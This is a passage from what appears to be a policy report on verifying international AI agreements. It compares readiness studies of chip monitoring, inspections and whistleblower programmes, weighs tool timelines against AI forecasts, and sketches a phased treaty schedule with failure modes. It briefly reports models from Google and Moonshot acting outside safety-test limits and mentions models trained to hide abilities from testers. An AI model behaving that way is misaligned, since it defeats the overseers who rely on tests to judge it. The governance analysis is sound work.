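The European Commission comes closest, since it is questioning American companies even though Washington opposes international regulation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep enforcing the rules despite that opposition. The Commission has leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because they would not want to lose access to the European market. It has no such leverage over a military data centre, which has nothing to sell in Europe. A Chinese or American government laboratory could ignore the Commission's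 questions without risking a fine.

Arms control offers a better model for this part of the problem than anything in AI so far. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams saw much less of the factories than METR sees of Anthropic, but a treaty gave them the right to be there, and a government that expelled the other side's inspectors could expect to have its own expelled.

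No AI body has that kind of reciprocal access. Washington and Beijing could try it on something small, such as a joint inquiry into one incident in each country. The German Marshall Fund notes that models from both Google and the Chinese company Moonshot have acted outside the intended limits of safety tests, so both governments have a case to offer. It also says the two countries' recent talks produced little except frustration. Such an inquiry would require hardly any new technology, and it would be informative even if one side refused to let the other's engineers see the logs.

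## Expert judgement: how long the tools will take and how powers could be phased

Published estimates of when tools for verifying an AI agreement could be ready run from now to the mid-2030s. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 cover most of that range. They disagree less about the engineering than their dates suggest, because each assumes a different kind of cheat, inspector and rule.

### Four readiness studies

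Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI hardware, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules on it, and rated the readiness of each. A "currently deployable" mechanism already exists as a working prototype or product. A "near-term" one needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept.

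Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature, which is mostly right. Of the six mechanisms Ansari puts at the core of treaty verification, four still require R&D: on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, guarantee processors and hardware off-switches. But physical inspection is deployable now, and so are some controls on chip factories and their equipment. The ratings are one researcher's reading of public sources, and Ansari acknowledges that companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead.

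*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews as well as the literature. It proposes six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside the AI chips record what the chips do.
2. Network taps intercept the data passing between chips.
3. Power meters and similar sensors measure the chips from outside, and trusted computers check the declared work against the readings.
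4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies look for violations independently.

In a finished system, each of the six layers could verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat them all. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start soonest. A determined state could probably get round the other three until engineers make much more progress.

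Nobody knows how well the people-based layers would work alone. Suppose whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret training project. If the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In the inspection game, that would deter the low-stakes breach, which needed a 20% chance of exposure, but not the high-stakes one, which needed 80%. But the chances are probably not independent, because a small and loyal team could defeat all three together, so the true figure might be much closer to 30%. Since a team's loyalty does not reduce its electricity use, even a mediocre power meter would be a valuable addition.

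In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assessed which agreements states could verify today and which would take five years of serious effort. They think states can already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal. They think states cannot yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could after those five years. For detailed rules on AI weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period.

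They are optimistic about data centres despite making pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that armed forces will use AI for secret work. One scheme they describe would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use for confidential tests.

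Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Krawec rated a public database of news, research papers and company announcements as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. (Epoch AI's lists of chips and data centres already do part of this job.) Krawec gave voluntary reporting by AI companies a medium rating and an itemised inventory of the hardware in each data centre a low one.

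Listing chips and servers is not technically hard, and Ansari rates a chip registry as near-term. Krawec gives the inventory a low rating because no international body has the power to demand it, a problem that more engineering would not fix.

### Why the answers differ

| Study | Who might cheat | Access assumed | What inspectors verify | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | Companies, other private groups and states | Ranges from voluntary cooperation to treaty inspection | Mostly the amount and type of computation | Most core treaty tools still need R&D |
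| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | A state determined to hide a breach | Devices in data centres and contact with staff | Work that uses thousands of chips for months | People-based methods could start soonest |
| Harack and colleagues | States with military secrets to protect | Monitoring hardware and a jointly checked data centre | Five families of agreement | Data-centre rules verifiable within a few years |
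| Krawec | No particular adversary | Ranges from public information to compulsory reports | Model development and hardware | Some tools need an authority more than technology |

The usefulness of software that recognises AI training from power and network data depends heavily on whether the operator is trying to evade it. Ansari rates it as deployable where operators cooperate, while the RAND paper expects a hostile state to get round such sensors for now.

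Ansari also sets a lower standard for hardware than "tamper-proof". A government laboratory could break into a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be very expensive, so it may be enough if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later. A back door added during design or manufacturing is a more serious danger because it would affect every chip.

How hard verification is depends as much on the rule as on the adversary. If a treaty required a data centre to stay switched off, an inspector could verify that today. A rule that lets the chips serve customers but not train models requires much better tools. A rule that allows some uses of a finished model and forbids others is harder still to verify. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) argues for a treaty but acknowledges that benign and dangerous uses of AI are hard to tell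 apart. A stricter agreement is therefore often easier to verify, though governments will be less willing to sign it.

These four studies are also connected, so their agreement should count for somewhat less than agreement among four independent teams. Miles Brundage helped write both the RAND paper and the one by Harack and colleagues. Harack's 26 co-authors also include Scher and Onni Aarne, and Ansari relies on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues of how long on-chip mechanisms would take.

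### Tool timelines and AI forecasts

Aarne and colleagues estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take about four more years to spread widely enough. The total is about five and a half to eight years, so if the firms started in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Ansari thinks governments may not have that long. They can insist on new chip features only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and in Ansari's scenarios that leverage erodes by about 2032 at the earliest and 2036 at the latest. Those dates are rough judgements, but they leave little spare time to develop the tools.

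Four years might be too long for the second phase, because new chips would soon outnumber the old ones. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

The shorter estimate from Harack and colleagues is compatible with this, because operators can install monitoring hardware in a data centre without waiting for a new generation of chips.

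| What would be ready | Time needed | Date if work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic whistleblower programmes and interviews | Months | 2027 |
| Verification of data-centre rules | Up to 5 years | By the end of 2031 |
| Widespread on-chip mechanisms | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to the end of 2034 |
| Specialised instruments, at the IAEA's pace | 18 years after the first inspection | 2045 |
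| Wider inspection rights, at the IAEA's pace | 40 years after the founding treaty | 2067 |

Some forecasters expect AI to transform its own development before any of the technical tools in that table are ready. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's researchers, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The project shortened its forecasts slightly again in August. By November, everyone who wrote its latest update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development a great deal. If so, even the quickest on-chip programme would finish about five years after such AI arrived.

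Other forecasts leave much more time. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts that spring when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and their median answer was 2050. The two forecasts concern different milestones, so their dates are only roughly comparable.

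The IAEA's pace would be fast enough only if the longest of these forecasts is right, and even then only for the instruments. A government can fund the tools without deciding which forecast is right. If they are ready ten years early, it will have wasted some money and may have to update them, but if they are five years late, what the agreement was meant to prevent may already have happened.

The short forecasts assume no major slowdown, so they do not make an agreement pointless. A crude agreement that restrained the largest training runs could allow more time to build better verification tools. But monitoring becomes less adequate as chips accumulate, as Gan showed for a pause between two rivals. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues addresses this by letting its governing council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. AI systems might also speed up the design of verification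 devices, but they would probably do less to speed up the replacement of old chips.

### Ways to phase an agency's powers

Governments sometimes sign a framework treaty first and add the demanding obligations in later protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did not limit any chemical, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. The protocol also lets its members tighten existing limits by a special majority vote, which binds every member without new ratification. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower a FLOP threshold.

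The weakness of this approach is that states may never agree on the protocol. Negotiators worked for years on one for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the convention still has no inspectors.

Another option is to fix the dates in advance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI. Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear forces in three phases over seven years. They could commit to dates because they already knew how to count missiles. They also agreed to share nearly all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights. Promising that an AI monitoring device will work by a certain date would be much riskier while the device is still being invented.

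Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path with six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and early research on verification. In the second stage, they would set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and notify each other before large training runs. In the third, they would test ways of monitoring chip use while negotiating limits, and the full agreement would follow in the fourth. The last two stages concern making superintelligence safe. The channel the two governments agreed in September 2026 resembles a small part of the second stage.

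Once the agreement was in force, its timetable for bringing chips under monitoring would be very short. The last column below assumes that the chips run at full speed.

| Clusters larger than | Monitoring begins by | Time a cluster of this size needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

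The deadlines roughly match the time that the smallest cluster in each group would need to exceed the agreement's training limit, so larger clusters in the same group could exceed it before their deadline. For example, inspectors would have until day 10 to start monitoring a cluster of 9,000 H100s, which could finish a forbidden run in just over three days even at 40% of full speed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips. Their timetable also assumes that governments have located most large clusters before the agreement begins. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

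As a fallback for immature tools, both drafts require owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance that they are being used within the rules. This gives owners a strong reason to help the tools succeed. It could also be very expensive, which gives a government that doubts the tools will be ready good reason not to sign. At 2025 prices, a data centre with 100,000 H100s contains about $3.1 billion of chips. If the chips have a useful life of five years, leaving them idle for one year would waste roughly $600 million.

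A milder design would make each new power depend on a successful field trial. Ansari warns against enacting rules that assume immature tools already work, because nobody can enforce such rules and the regulator loses credibility. A trial condition would avoid this problem and still settle in advance what access inspectors will get if the tool works.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the studies proposes it. In it, two rival states have agreed to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP.

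| Power | Test that unlocks it | Fallback if the tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lists of data centres and large training runs, and count chips at declared sites | None, so this power begins at once | Inspectors count by hand and the state explains any gap |
| Keep network recorders and power meters in declared data centres | The devices catch at least 28 of 30 hidden training runs, with no more than one false alarm a month | The owner keeps connections between groups of chips too slow for efficient large-scale training |
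| Make 20 short-notice inspections a year instead of two | The agency finds eight of ten medium-sized data centres that the host left off a practice list | The limit stays at two |
| Require tests of a model before its release | Testers from both states separately find abilities that developers trained practice models to hide | Tests can trigger restrictions, but a pass does not certify that a model is safe |
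| Replace resident inspectors with on-chip meters | Laboratories in both states fail to alter a meter without leaving traces | The inspectors stay |

The limit of 20 short-notice inspections comes from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft. The last row reduces the agency's physical access because better tools should eventually make some on-site inspectors unnecessary.

The pass mark of 28 out of 30 is meant to show that the devices catch more than 80% of hidden runs, the level that the high-stakes breach required. Devices that caught only 80% would pass about 4% of the time, compared with 41% for those that caught 90% and 81% for those that caught 95%. Because good devices can fail through bad luck, the engineers should get a second attempt. They should not get unlimited attempts, because devices with an 80% detection rate would have about a 36% chance of passing at least one of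 ten trials.

A panel of five engineers would decide whether a tool had passed. Each state would appoint one, and the other three would come from a list that both states approved before signing. The panel would apply written criteria and publish its decision within 60 days. If the tool passed, the new power would take effect unless both states objected. If one state blocked a trial, the fallback would apply to its data centres until the trial took place.

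### How the schedule could fail

Even if a treaty removes a state's veto over decisions, the state can regain one by blocking appointments. At the World Trade Organization, an appeals ruling is binding unless every member agrees to reject it, so the losing country cannot block it alone. But appointing the appeals judges requires consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the appeals body was left with too few judges to hear new appeals. A state could stop the illustrative panel in the same way by refusing to replace an engineer who resigned, so the treaty should name substitutes from the start.

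Scher and colleagues' draft gives the United States and China each a veto over the technical body's decisions. The body's director-general could change a training threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The related draft instead leaves most decisions to a majority of a 15-member council, so eight members could outvote both superpowers. This would prevent deadlock but make the superpowers less likely to join. An agreement that depends on those two countries probably has to give them a veto at the highest level, and the best negotiators can do is keep it out of technical decisions.

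A second danger is that no trial is ever accepted as a pass. A state that doesn't want inspectors can say that the test site was unrepresentative, or ask for another trial whenever a new chip comes out. Some of these objections will be correct, but the fallback still has to leave the objecting state worse off, or that state will have little reason to settle the dispute.

A state that plans to cheat has the opposite incentive. Its engineers may find a disguise that defeats the device, keep quiet about it during the trial and use it afterwards. The device would then get an excellent score even though the state could defeat it. Independent attackers might find the same weakness if offered a large cash prize. Each pass should also expire after a year or when the hardware changes. But a trial can only measure how the device performs against the attacks that people try.

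Thresholds can become outdated while people are still arguing about the tools. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falling by a factor of three each year. Their draft provides for a review conference every three years, and at that rate the computation needed would fall by a factor of 27 between conferences. Sudden advances are harder to plan for. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Their draft tries to prevent such advances by restricting research, which would require another kind of verification.

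The illustrative agreement could lower its threshold threefold each year unless the panel chose another figure. Within two years, satellites would probably miss a site big enough for a month-long run at the new threshold, so the agency would need its power to make extra short-notice inspections. If the trial for that power had failed, the panel would have to choose between a threshold that inspectors could enforce and one that still covered the dangerous models.
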